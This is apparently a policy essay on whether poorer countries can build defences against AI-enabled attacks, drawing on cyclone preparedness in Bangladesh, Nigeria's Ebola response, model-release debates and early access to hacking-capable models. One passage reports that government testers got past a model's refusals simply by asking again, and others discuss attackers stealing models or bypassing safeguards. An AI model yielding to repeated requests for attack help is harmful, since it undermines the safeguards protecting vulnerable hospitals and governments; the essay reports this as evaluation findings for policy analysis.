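The writers' main claim is that trust, personal networks and working public institutions are very hard to build quickly. Bangladesh has a long record against which to test this. In November 1970, a cyclone flooded the low islands of what was then East Pakistan and killed more people than any other tropical storm on record. Estimates of the death tolls differ. In the table below, the higher figures for 1970 and 2007 come from *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, by Haque, Hashizume and colleagues, and the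 lower ones are official figures from *Bay of Bengal's October cyclones grow 'less frequent, more intense'* (2026). The toll for 2020 comes from *A comprehensive review on sustainable coastal zone management in Bangladesh*, and most of the shelter counts come from The New Humanitarian's *How Bangladesh is beating the odds on climate disaster deaths*.

| Cyclone | Deaths in Bangladesh | Shelters |
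|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 300,000 to 500,000 | 44 |
| Gorky, 1991 | about 140,000 | 512 |
| Sidr, 2007 | 3,363 to 4,234 | about 1,500 |
| Amphan, 2020 | about 20 | over 14,000 |

The population more than doubled over the same period. The last count of shelters includes temporary ones, many of them in schools.

In 1970 the country had two coastal radars, and satellite pictures could take up to 23 hours to arrive from abroad. Some survivors say nobody warned them. The government and the Red Crescent then set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, which trained villagers to pass on warnings and help people to shelters. It now has about 76,000 volunteers in some 3,800 village units, with ten women and ten men in each. They go from door to door with megaphones, hand-operated sirens and flags, with one flag meaning caution, two danger and three great danger. Text messages, radio and mosque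 loudspeakers carry the same warning. Before Amphan, about 2.4 million people moved to shelters.

Building shelters was not enough, because people also had to be willing to use them. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* reports that after cyclones in 1960 and 1961 the government built 132 council offices whose upper floors were meant as shelters, but The New Humanitarian counts only 44 shelters in operation in 1970. In the 1991 cyclone, flooding left only two in five shelters usable. Many people stayed at home because they feared for their cattle, had heard false alarms before or thought their house would stand. Newer shelters have room for animals and separate areas for women, but the head of the disaster management department says in Prothom Alo's *Following disaster warnings reduces risk* that many people are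 still reluctant to go.

The fall in deaths is too large to dismiss, but preparation alone achieved less than the table suggests. Storms differ in strength, in where they strike and in the tide when they arrive. *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones* finds that two storms caused more than two-thirds of all cyclone deaths worldwide between 1980 and 2009, so any trend depends on a few rare events. Bangladeshis also became richer and better educated, and more of them live in brick or concrete houses. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues believe that shelters, embankments and public education have saved millions of lives, but acknowledge that nobody has measured the precise effect of any of them. The New Humanitarian, however, cites a study that credits the shelters with a 75 per cent reduction in deaths between 1990 and 2015.

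A comparison with Myanmar is more persuasive. Cyclone Nargis struck there in 2008, six months after Sidr hit Bangladesh, leaving more than 140,000 people dead or presumed dead. The New Humanitarian describes the two storms as similar. International forecasters had warned of Nargis several days ahead, but Myanmar's authorities passed the warning on badly, evacuated people late and had published nothing about shelters. Both countries were poor. Geography and the storms' exact paths may explain part of the difference in deaths, but hardly all of it.

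Bangladesh shows that a very poor country can build an effective institution, but that it may take decades. Cyclones Bhola and Sidr were 37 years apart, and a cyclone in 1991, about twenty years into the programme, still killed some 140,000 people. It may have helped that the volunteers had only one job. Haque, Haider and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Resilience from the Grassroots* that agencies in India, Pakistan and the Philippines handle many hazards through several layers of government, whereas the Bangladeshi programme concentrates on cyclones and sets up the same simple unit in every village. Haque directs the programme, so he is not neutral, and he and his co-authors say they lack the data to compare the designs properly.

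### Building: Ebola in Nigeria

Nigeria built something useful much faster. On 20 July 2014 a sick man flew from Liberia, where Ebola was spreading, to Lagos, a city of 21 million people. He told the hospital he had not been near anyone with the disease, and doctors first treated him for malaria. When he did not improve, they considered where he had come from, isolated him and sent his blood to a university laboratory in Lagos, which confirmed Ebola. By then he might have infected 72 people at the airport and the hospital. *Infectious disease outbreak preparedness and response in Nigeria* quotes predictions of an "apocalyptic urban outbreak".

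Nigeria's 2014 Ebola outbreak ended with 20 cases and 8 deaths. *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues, 2014) describes how the authorities opened an emergency centre on 23 July and put one manager, chosen for his experience rather than his rank, in charge of six teams. More than 150 tracers looked for everyone who had been near a patient and took their temperature every day for three weeks, making about 18,500 visits. One contact evaded them, flew to Port Harcourt and started a second cluster there. *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) gives a final count of 892 contacts, of whom the tracers lost only one. The WHO declared Nigeria free of Ebola on 20 October, after 93 days.

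The Ebola centre could open within three days because Nigeria already had one like it for polio. Polio cases had risen from 21 in 2010 to 122 in 2012, partly because the government and its foreign partners coordinated badly and many parents distrusted the vaccine. In October 2012 the government put senior people from all the organisations in one building, under one manager, with daily data from the field. Its deputy manager became the manager for Ebola and brought some of his staff. People who had searched villages for paralysed children traced Ebola contacts, using the mobile-phone software that had tracked vaccination teams. When contacts refused a visit, staff who had learned to talk to parents opposed to the vaccine spoke to them.

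The polio centre was only 21 months old, but it drew on years of work, so it doesn't show that institutions can be built quickly. Nigeria had run a polio programme for much longer, with staff in every state, and had been training its own field epidemiologists since 2008. Foreign organisations supplied many of the experts, and the Gates Foundation paid to set up and maintain the centres. A new manager and a shared room made these people far more effective within two years, but could not have done so in a country without them.

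Braka, Adamu and colleagues (2023), in *The role of polio emergency operations centers*, put the cost of renting and running Nigeria's national centre and seven state centres at about $5.6 million a year. The true cost was higher, because most of the staff were paid from other budgets. All 18 officials and partners they questioned said the centres had played a significant role in stopping wild polio, but all 18 had some connection with the polio programme. Even so, 56 per cent thought Nigeria would need outside support to pay for the extra resources the centres required for other work, so a donor who builds such a centre should expect to go on paying for it.

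Luck and timing also helped Nigeria. Ebola had been spreading in Guinea since December 2013 and had reached many villages before anyone identified it. Nigeria faced a single traveller, in a city with a laboratory that could test for the virus, when doctors in the region already knew of the epidemic. *Health-system resilience* (Kieny, Evans and colleagues, 2014) attributes the disaster in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone partly to too few health workers and weak surveillance and drug supplies. Those three countries had about 28,600 cases by March 2016, according to *The link between the West African Ebola outbreak and health systems*. Nigeria's early warning, as well as its institutions, explains some of the difference between its outbreak and theirs.

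Nigeria also had serious problems. Federal money arrived slowly, so Lagos State and foreign partners paid for the first weeks. Few health workers would staff the isolation ward, understandably, since 11 of the 19 confirmed patients were health workers. No community in Rivers State, where Port Harcourt lies, wanted a treatment centre nearby.

### From a familiar hazard to a new one

Bangladesh had been through many cyclones before it prepared for them, and Nigeria's doctors knew what Ebola was. An attack aided by AI may be unlike anything a country has seen, so it matters how much of an institution's skill applies to a new kind of hazard.

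Nigeria's polio centres later helped to respond to measles, yellow fever, meningitis and COVID-19, which is encouraging for other infectious diseases. All of these call for people who can find the sick, visit families and explain what they are doing. Contact tracing worked less well against COVID-19 than against Ebola. People with Ebola become infectious only once they have symptoms, so tracers who check contacts' temperatures can isolate them in time, whereas people with COVID-19 often infected others before they felt ill. The contact tracing that worked in Lagos would probably fail against an engineered virus that spread like COVID-19, but the laboratories, the single chain of command and the practice in talking to the public would still be useful.

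The results in Bangladesh are more mixed. Since 2018 the cyclone programme has worked in the camps at Cox's Bazar, where Rohingya refugees from Myanmar live on steep, bare slopes. It has adapted its methods there to mudslides and flash floods, and in July 2026 heavy rain brought both. *Week of floodwaters kill 51 in southeastern Bangladesh, threaten to spread* (Sakib, 2026) reports that 28 of the dead were in Cox's Bazar district, 13 of them refugees. The volunteers may have prevented more deaths, but nobody knows how many.

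Lightning kills about 300 to 350 Bangladeshis a year, according to *Lightning, landslides and extreme rainfall test Bangladesh's disaster preparedness* (2026), many more than Amphan did. Forecasters can follow a cyclone for days while volunteers go from house to house. Lightning and landslides give them little time, and a farmer caught in an open field can't reach a shelter several villages away in time. Bangladesh has the volunteers and the public's trust, but its system also depends on days of warning.

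A cyberattack may give no warning. If malware shut down a country's hospitals, an emergency centre like the one in Lagos could still decide which hospitals should take patients, send staff to help with paper records and tell the public what was happening. Its contact tracers could not remove the malware, and the attack might also disable the phones and databases they rely on. The Bangladeshi volunteers would cope better with losing phones and databases, since their megaphones and flags work without a network.

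General skills such as command, logistics and public communication seem to carry over fairly well from one threat to another, while detection methods and specialist knowledge often don't. A donor who worries about unfamiliar threats has good reason to pay for an emergency centre that handles several hazards and practises regularly on ordinary outbreaks. The donor would still have to pay separately for engineers who can rebuild a hospital's computer system.

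### Spreading products instead of institutions

If institutions take so long to build, it may be better to give people things that protect them without much help from the state. The writers who doubt that poor countries can adapt in time want researchers to use AI to develop protective products that are not themselves AI, such as drugs that work against many viruses, hardier crops, cheaper desalination and ways to wipe out malaria. AI companies have discussed promising to share any enormous future profits with the world, and the writers suggest that poor regions might gain more from such products than from cash. They rightly admit that cash may be hard to beat locally, since a family can spend it on whatever it lacks most.

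Hardy crops are close to the ideal of a defence that can be copied. Plant breeders developed rice that survives about two weeks under water, and within a decade of its release millions of farmers in South and South-East Asia were growing it. Farmers can save seed for the next season and share it with neighbours, so the state has little to do after the first distribution. But the breeding took many years and relied on public research institutes. The rice protects against floods but would not help in the cold of a nuclear winter.

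A broad antiviral would need more support. Existing flu drugs work best when taken within about two days of the first symptoms, so in that time a patient must recognise the illness, reach a clinic or pharmacy and find the drug in stock. In a district without a clinic, a drug that people could take as a precaution and store without a refrigerator would do much more good than a slightly more effective one that needed an injection. Companies that sell to rich patients have little reason to aim for such features, but a donor could pay researchers to do so from the start.

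Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a more general case for defensive technology in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He argues that people can be safe without giving anyone great power when defence is easy, as it long was in mountainous Switzerland. When attack is easy, they either suffer attacks or accept a ruler strong enough to prevent them, who may become a danger in turn. Because inventions can make either attack or defence easier, he thinks society should speed up the defensive ones instead of speeding up or slowing down all technology. His examples include air filters, vaccines, software with fewer flaws, infrastructure that works when central systems fail, and tools that help people judge claims online.

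Buterin's preference for defences that need no strong central authority suits places that don't have one, though he was not writing mainly about poorer countries. An air filter protects the children in a classroom even if the health ministry is unresponsive, but it needs electricity and replacement filters, which many schools could not count on. His argument also depends on somebody being able to tell in advance which inventions will favour defence, and inventors have often been wrong about that. His approach would also give little protection against an AI system that could get around whatever defences people had designed.

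### Tools that also serve attackers

Many defensive tools can also help attackers. Attackers can run the same programs that defenders use to find flaws in software. Research on how a virus might evolve can guide vaccine makers, but also someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. Even a software patch can help attackers, because they can compare the new version with the old one, see what the company corrected, and attack anyone who has not yet updated.

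Finding more software flaws can leave poorer countries worse off. Suppose criminals know of 10 flaws in a program that hospitals use everywhere. A new AI tool finds 100, including those 10, and the manufacturer publishes patches for all of them. A hospital in Sweden removes all the known flaws by installing the patches within a week. A hospital in Malawi takes a year, and for most of that time criminals can study the patches and use any of the 100 flaws against it. These numbers are invented, and criminals with AI tools might have found most of the flaws anyway. A donor who pays for finding flaws should therefore also pay for installing patches where this is slow. Giving the most exposed defenders a head start can also help, as AI companies do when they offer early access to a restricted model, but a few weeks are useless to a hospital that needs a year.

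The objection is much weaker against other defences. Flood-tolerant rice, grain stores and cyclone shelters have no obvious use as weapons. Air filters and masks are nearly as harmless, though they might protect a terrorist from his own virus. A vaccine or antiviral would protect him better if he could get it, but distributing it widely would remove most of his advantage by protecting his potential victims too. Lists of dangerous DNA sequences, which companies need for screening, are riskier because an attacker could learn from them. Some screening systems address this by encrypting both the list and the customer's order.

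## Whether defences at home justify releasing risky AI to the world

A company that has built a risky AI model may cite its own country's defences as a reason to release it. If the hospitals there have patched their software and the sellers of synthetic DNA screen every order, an attacker who had the model could do little damage. As a set of premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. The model could help people do serious harm.
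2. Defences in the company's home country would keep that harm small.
3. A company may release a model if the harm it would do is small compared with its benefits.
4. So this company may release this model.

The writers who doubt that most poor countries can adapt by 2030 object that release is worldwide but resilience is local:

1. Once a company releases a model to everyone, attackers can use it against people in any country.
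2. A country's defences mostly protect its own people.
3. Many countries will lack such defences when the model comes out.
4. So the harm could be large even if little of it would occur in the company's home country.

The objection succeeds. To justify release, the company has to show that the harm would be small worldwide, and good defences at home are evidence of this for only one country. But release could still be right, because the benefits could outweigh the harm. Suppose that each year a model would cause 100 deaths in the United States and prevent 1,000 by helping doctors, while causing 5,000 deaths elsewhere and preventing 3,000. Release would save a net 900 American lives a year, but worldwide it would cause 1,100 more deaths than it prevented. If the model prevented 7,000 deaths elsewhere instead of 3,000, release would save a net 2,900 lives worldwide.

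Selling the model only in well-defended countries would not solve the problem, because a criminal in Chicago can use it against a bank in Lusaka. Some defences, such as software patches, cross borders, so the objection is strongest for defences such as emergency teams and backup power, which protect only the places that have them.

The writers also suspect that misuse is more likely in some of the least protected places. Militants in a civil war, for example, have a motive to adapt a powerful model for fighting. The writers acknowledge that this is a guess, and it applies much less to poor countries at peace.

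### Why a dangerous capability gets cheap

How long other countries have to prepare depends on how fast a dangerous capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack power grids or release new pathogens, that some people will try, and that governments can't yet reliably stop them. She rejects the common conclusion that the only solution is to keep such AI from most people indefinitely.

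Like Bernardi and colleagues, she starts from the fact that matching a given AI capability gets cheaper over time. The best model costs more to train each year, so only a few companies can build it and governments can keep track of them. But a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for an attack, such as one that can help a novice hack the American power grid.

If the cost of a capability always fell as fast as Mosaic claimed for GPT-3, to a tenth in two years, then after t years it would be

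C(t) = C₀ · 10^(−t/2)

where C₀ is the cost at first. A capability that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. An attacker may not even have to pay that much. If someone publishes an open-weight model, which is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the attacker pays only for the computing to run it. Toner points out that a task which needs a world-class computing centre can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

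She compares this with an imaginary world where the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year.

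Toner wants governments to prepare during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. They could help the operators of power stations and water systems rework their security, stockpile protective equipment, and pay for drugs that work against many viruses. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in either field. Governments could also lengthen the buffer by modestly delaying wide access, or start preparing earlier by testing how much new models help people with dangerous tasks. For models that can help novices make known pathogens, she thought the buffer had already begun when she wrote.

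Toner accepts that this might not work. She would be pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, amid economic and political upheaval. Someone might suddenly find a way to make already public models much better at hacking, or the operators of essential services might be unable to change in time. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that societies could adapt to an AI system that escaped human control.

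### The case for keeping it scarce

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the case for non-proliferation that Toner criticises. They would let a technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it helps attackers more, they would restrict it when it could cause catastrophic harm, but consider the choice debatable when the harm would stay local. They would restrict AI that can design pathogens or attack essential services.

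For diseases, their reason is that a virus copies itself, so it can spread while researchers are still looking for a treatment. For essential services, their reason is that operators can take years or even decades to install patches, for instance because a power station can't stop for an update or the company that wrote its software has gone out of business. Operators also have to fix every flaw, because an attacker needs to find only one.

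Hendrycks and colleagues propose three kinds of control. Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips and track where the chips are, partly through features that let a chip report its location. AI companies would guard their models' parameters against terrorists and disloyal staff, though Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible to keep the parameters from a superpower's spies. Companies would also train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers who need sensitive capabilities for legitimate research. Countries would agree never to publish the parameters of a model as capable as an expert virologist, because nobody can take them back.

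The two sides are closer than they sound, and disagree mainly about whether restriction can last. Toner favours keeping new capabilities private for months or years, and she thinks chip controls could limit who builds the most advanced models, though they can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. Her argument that falling costs will undermine restriction is hard to answer, so a government that relies on permanent restriction will probably fail. But more time alone won't protect a hospital if the company that made its software is gone, because nobody is left to write a patch. Many poorer countries have a lot of old equipment and little money to replace it, so they need both more time and more help using that time.

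Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that trying to keep risky AI from spreading could delay it by at most a few months, and that a longer delay would require governments to control what researchers and companies may publish. Even then, a cheaper training method could defeat the controls. They point out that free programs have for years found software flaws far faster than people can, and that defenders made these programs a standard tool. They admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful (teenagers brought down some of the biggest websites) and that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk now.

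This history is encouraging for well-staffed software companies, but less so for a hospital with nobody to run the tools. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American federal government is bad at providing these. A government with far fewer trained staff could find providing them even harder.

### How long a country is exposed

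A country is exposed while attackers have a capability and its own defence against that capability is not ready. Count in months from the capability's first appearance, and let a be the month when attackers get it and d the month when the country's defence is ready. The exposed period is

E = max(0, d − a)

so it is zero if the defence is ready first.

The lag between the best private models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough value for a. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, used an index combining many tests to estimate that the lag had averaged four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Suppose a is four months, one country is ready at month 3 and another is ready at month 24. The middle row below gives their exposed periods, and the other rows give those periods if attackers got the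 capability at once or after a year.

| Attackers get the capability | State ready at month 3 | Country ready at month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 3 months | 24 months |
| After 4 months | 0 | 20 months |
| After 12 months | 0 | 12 months |

With a lag of four months, officials in the first state could truthfully report that their defences were ready in time, even though the second country faced 20 months of danger. Lengthening the lag to twelve months would spare the second country eight of those months and would not affect the first. Helping the second country prepare eight months sooner would reduce its danger by the same amount. But a longer lag would help every country that was not ready, while faster preparation would take work in each one.

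The table also shows that one company can achieve little alone. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in month 4, a company that keeps its own model private gives the slower country only four more months. Restraint is a weakest-link good, because the least careful developer determines when attackers get the capability. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, so American restraint would gain little time unless those companies also held back.

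The lag differs between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about how to assemble furniture. For hacking, the best evidence comes from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the long attacks.

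Safeguards hardly slowed the testers down. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past its refusals by asking again a few times. Price would not stop many attackers either. At advertised prices, a long attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek got less far. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-run bank.

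The lag may also be longer for the most dangerous hacking skills. Two private models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has measured, and we can't tell from AISI's results for older models how soon open-weight models will match these two. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at attacking software. Some analysts think public tests understate the general lag by almost half. Even if a were 8 months instead of 4, the slower country in the example would still be exposed for 16 months.

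The slower country may remain exposed even after its first defence is ready. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every 12 months, attackers get each one 4 months later, and the country needs 24 months to prepare for each. It is exposed to the first capability from month 4 to month 24, but the second reaches attackers in month 16. From month 4 on, the country is always exposed to at least one capability, even if it works on several defences at once. This happens whenever the exposed period is longer than the interval between new capabilities. General measures such as offline backups could end this constant exposure, because a country does not have to rebuild them for each new threat.

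A hacking tool can do less direct damage in a country with few digital systems, so months of exposure don't measure harm. A country can also be partly ready. For example, a capital's banks may be ready long before its hospitals. Some attackers might not need to wait for open-weight models because they could steal a private model or bypass its safeguards, which would leave countries almost no time to prepare.

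### Who received early access

Defenders usually have to start before a capability is public if they are to be ready before attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. NDTV's *India Among 15 Countries Granted Access To Anthropic's Powerful 'Mythos' AI* (2026) describes the first partners as mostly American companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

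Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. It did not name the countries. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* repeats a Financial Times list of 14: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only low- or middle-income country among them, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. The list is incomplete and, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, came from a single unnamed person, so a few other poorer countries may have had access.

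India's inclusion is consistent with its large software industry. Business Today cites a report that access would go to Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, which write software for companies around the world, and to the government's cyber emergency team.

Anthropic seems to have looked for partners whose failure would hurt the most people. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate a scarce and dangerous tool, but it puts small countries at a disadvantage. Malawi has a little over 20 million people, so even an attack that shut down its whole electricity grid would affect far fewer than 100 million.

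People in Malawi benefit indirectly when Microsoft fixes Windows or a partner repairs widely used free software. The new partners also include Swift, the network that carries payments between banks in most countries, according to Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*. But nobody in the programme is likely to check a tax system that a local contractor wrote for one ministry. The ministry's staff might not get a comparable tool until an open-weight model appears, and criminals would get it the same day.

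Access has widened since. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that the successor to Mythos Preview was available in its security product and would soon be in its partners' defensive tools. It also announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, which poorer countries use too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* reports that Anthropic intends to extend the programme to more places over time. It may have little time to do so. Mint reports that in June the company warned that other developers could release models of this class within 6 to 12 months without safeguards against misuse.

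### Remedies and the cost of delay

Staged release is the obvious compromise. A company first gives a model to selected defenders, then sells monitored access on its own servers, and publishes the parameters last or not at all. While the model stays on its servers, the company can ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. Publishing the parameters permanently removes these options, so that step needs the strictest test, which should cover countries with weak defences as well as the company's home country.

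Waiting until every country is ready could mean waiting for ever. A better rule is to wait another month only if

H > B

where H is the harm that attackers would do in that month in countries that are not ready, and B is the benefit that people everywhere would lose. Suppose attackers would kill 20 people a month in each of 60 unready countries, or 1,200 in all, while the model would save 900 lives a month worldwide. Then the company should wait. Once only 30 countries are unready, H falls to 600 and the company should release the model, even though people in those 30 countries will die as a result. (If each country's benefit goes mainly to its own people, the unready countries may well disagree.) Nobody has good estimates of H or B for a real model, so the rule is more useful for showing what a company has to argue about than for giving an answer.

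Poorer countries could lose a lot from delays in releasing open-weight models. AISI lists several advantages of these models: users can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to a particular task and pay only for computing, and no company can later change or withdraw them. A hospital in Tanzania could adapt one to Swahili and keep its patients' records on its own machines. Restrictions that seem prudent can also block technologies that turn out to protect people. The American government once tried to restrict encryption because criminals might use it, and encryption later became the basis of secure online banking.

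But delaying the newest model withholds only the abilities that public models lack. The hospital loses little by waiting if last year's model translates Swahili well enough, but a researcher who needs the newest model to design a malaria drug may lose a great deal. Companies can reduce that loss by letting verified researchers use the model on company servers, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for virologists. The checks would have to work as well for a laboratory in Dar es Salaam as for one in Boston, or the delay would mostly hurt people in poorer countries.

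The critics of careless release also suggest that developers should commit to strengthening defences wherever they deploy their models, perhaps through local organisations. This could work for a company that sells access country by country, though it might stop selling in a country where the duty cost more than the sales brought in. But a company that publishes its model's parameters has no list of places where it deploys them. It would be better to attach the duty to the release itself, for instance by requiring developers to pay into a fund for countries that are not ready. Hendrycks and colleagues would make developers partly liable when someone uses their models to cause great harm, which would also encourage caution. Victims in Malawi would benefit only if they could sue in a court that the company had to obey.

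Giving defenders earlier access doesn't deny anyone else the model's benefits, so it is the easiest of these remedies to justify. However, each additional organisation with access is another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model. A company could reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own servers and working through a trusted regional security team, which would use it to check software for several governments. Each government would still need programmers to fix the flaws the team found, so a donor who campaigns for early access should also help pay for them.

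## Sovereignty, consent and dependence on foreign defences

Much of the help that poorer countries could receive leaves their safety partly in foreign hands. An American company chooses which governments may use its model to check their software, and a foundation abroad decides whether to pay the programmers who fix what it finds. People who object to such arrangements often appeal to sovereignty, but they use the word for three different things:

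- Legal authority is a state's right to make and enforce rules for the people, resources and activities in its territory.
- Practical control is the ability to run, repair, change and switch off the systems a country relies on.
- Voice is a say in decisions made elsewhere that put the country's people at risk.

A country can be sovereign without being able to maintain its own defences or consent to the risks others impose on it. Ghana's parliament can pass any banking law it likes, but if a foreign company runs the banks' software, Ghanaians may be unable to repair it. They also have no say when a company in California releases an AI model that can break into it.

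Legal authority limits how outsiders can help, because a donor needs a government's consent to open a laboratory or send a virus sample abroad. Practical control affects which defences are worth funding, since a system that local staff can run may be better than a stronger one that they can't. Voice matters mostly for prevention, and a funder who wants poorer countries to have more say might do best to pay for their lawyers and scientists to take part in international talks, which is neither resilience at home nor safety work in a frontier state.

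### Indonesia's bird flu samples

In July 2005, Indonesia found its first human cases of H5N1, a bird flu that kills many of the people it infects. Its officials say it sent all its patients' samples to laboratories in the United States and Hong Kong until the end of 2006. These laboratories belonged to the WHO's influenza network, through which countries had freely shared flu viruses for about 50 years. Indonesia stopped sending samples in January 2007. Scientists needed them to see how the virus was changing, check whether drugs still worked and prepare vaccines.

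CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) summarises the reasons Indonesian officials gave in a medical journal. Under WHO guidance from 2005, laboratories were supposed to ask the country of origin before publishing results or passing a virus to outsiders. The officials complained that foreign scientists had presented findings without permission, or invited Indonesian co-authors only when a paper was nearly finished. Then they learned that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. They mainly feared that companies would turn free samples into vaccines that Indonesia couldn't afford. Siti Fadilah Supari, the health minister, told Butler (2007), in *Q&A*, that the network was "obviously unfair and opaque".

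The fear was realistic. *Donor Leverage and Access to Bird Flu Vaccines* quotes an editorial in *The Lancet*, which estimated that a pandemic would require 6.2 billion doses and that the world's factories had capacity for 500 million, about 8 per cent of that. Indonesia tried to get vaccines ahead of other countries by making a deal with Baxter, an American company. According to the American Society of International Law, Indonesia hoped to gain intellectual property rights over its samples and access to any vaccine made from them.

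But the refusal endangered people, including those in Indonesia, where more people had died from the virus than in any other country. Project Syndicate's *When "Sovereignty" Risks Global Health* describes as dangerous the idea that a state owns its viruses. It claims that since 2005 Indonesia had shared samples from only two of more than 135 infected people, which is hard to reconcile with the officials' claim that they sent everything until the end of 2006. On either account, scientists knew too little about the virus in Indonesia.

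Indonesia's legal case for withholding virus samples was stronger than its critics allowed. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (2008) finds the country's arguments plausible, because no treaty governed the virus-sharing network and the revised international health rules took effect only in June 2007. Those rules require states to share "public health information" but do not expressly require them to share samples, although the United States argued that withholding viruses would violate the rules. Indonesia also relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that gives states control over genetic resources in their territory. The paper objects that this treaty was meant to benefit countries that had looked after valuable plants and animals, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and the government was trying to get rid of it.

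That is a good objection to treating a virus as property, but not to demanding fair terms. Indonesian health workers collected the samples, and Indonesians were among the people most likely to need the vaccine. Indonesia could have had a duty to share its samples while richer countries had a duty to share the vaccine.

The dispute also complicates the case for funding laboratories abroad. In 2006 Indonesia had begun confirming its cases in its own laboratories, so it depended less on foreign ones when it stopped sending samples. A donor who improves a country's laboratories also makes it easier for that country to withhold its findings, unless the two sides have agreed on terms for sharing.

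### The Pandemic Agreement

Indonesia's protest led to new rules for sharing influenza viruses and vaccines in 2011. COVID-19 showed that there were no such rules for other diseases. In May 2025, the WHO's member states adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement (2025), under which countries would share dangerous pathogens and the benefits from them "on an equal footing". In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, drugs and tests it was producing. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and provide the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices.

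This would remove one of COVAX's problems, because the WHO would not have to queue behind rich buyers. It might not have stopped India from banning exports in 2021, because governments that join would only "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted and temporary. They would also keep almost all of their legal authority. The WHO could not order a state to close its borders, vaccinate people or impose a lockdown. Disputes would go to arbitration only if the governments involved agreed, and a state could leave after three years.

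None of this is in force. As of December 2026, no country has signed or ratified the Agreement, because signing cannot begin until the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopts an annex detailing the sharing system. Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex in May 2026, and the Assembly gave them another year. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they still aimed in mid-November to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that they planned three more sessions from January to March. The Agreement will take effect 30 days after the sixtieth ratification.

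The delay is largely about control. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival designs. African governments want each country to keep control of its samples and raw data, and users to accept binding duties to share benefits before they get access. The European Union wants more flexible rules and a system built on existing laboratories and databases. It would also let countries share pathogens outside the WHO system on their own terms, according to *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* (Cullinan, 2026). Algeria, speaking for the African group, warned that such parallel channels could preserve the arrangements that failed during COVID-19. The EU and other industrialised countries fear that contracts covering even early research would slow it down, burden small companies and tempt scientists to avoid the system.

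In December 2025 more than 80 states backed draft contracts that would tie access to benefits. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* reports that Indonesia, now speaking for a group of mostly developing countries, said in November 2026 that the group did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

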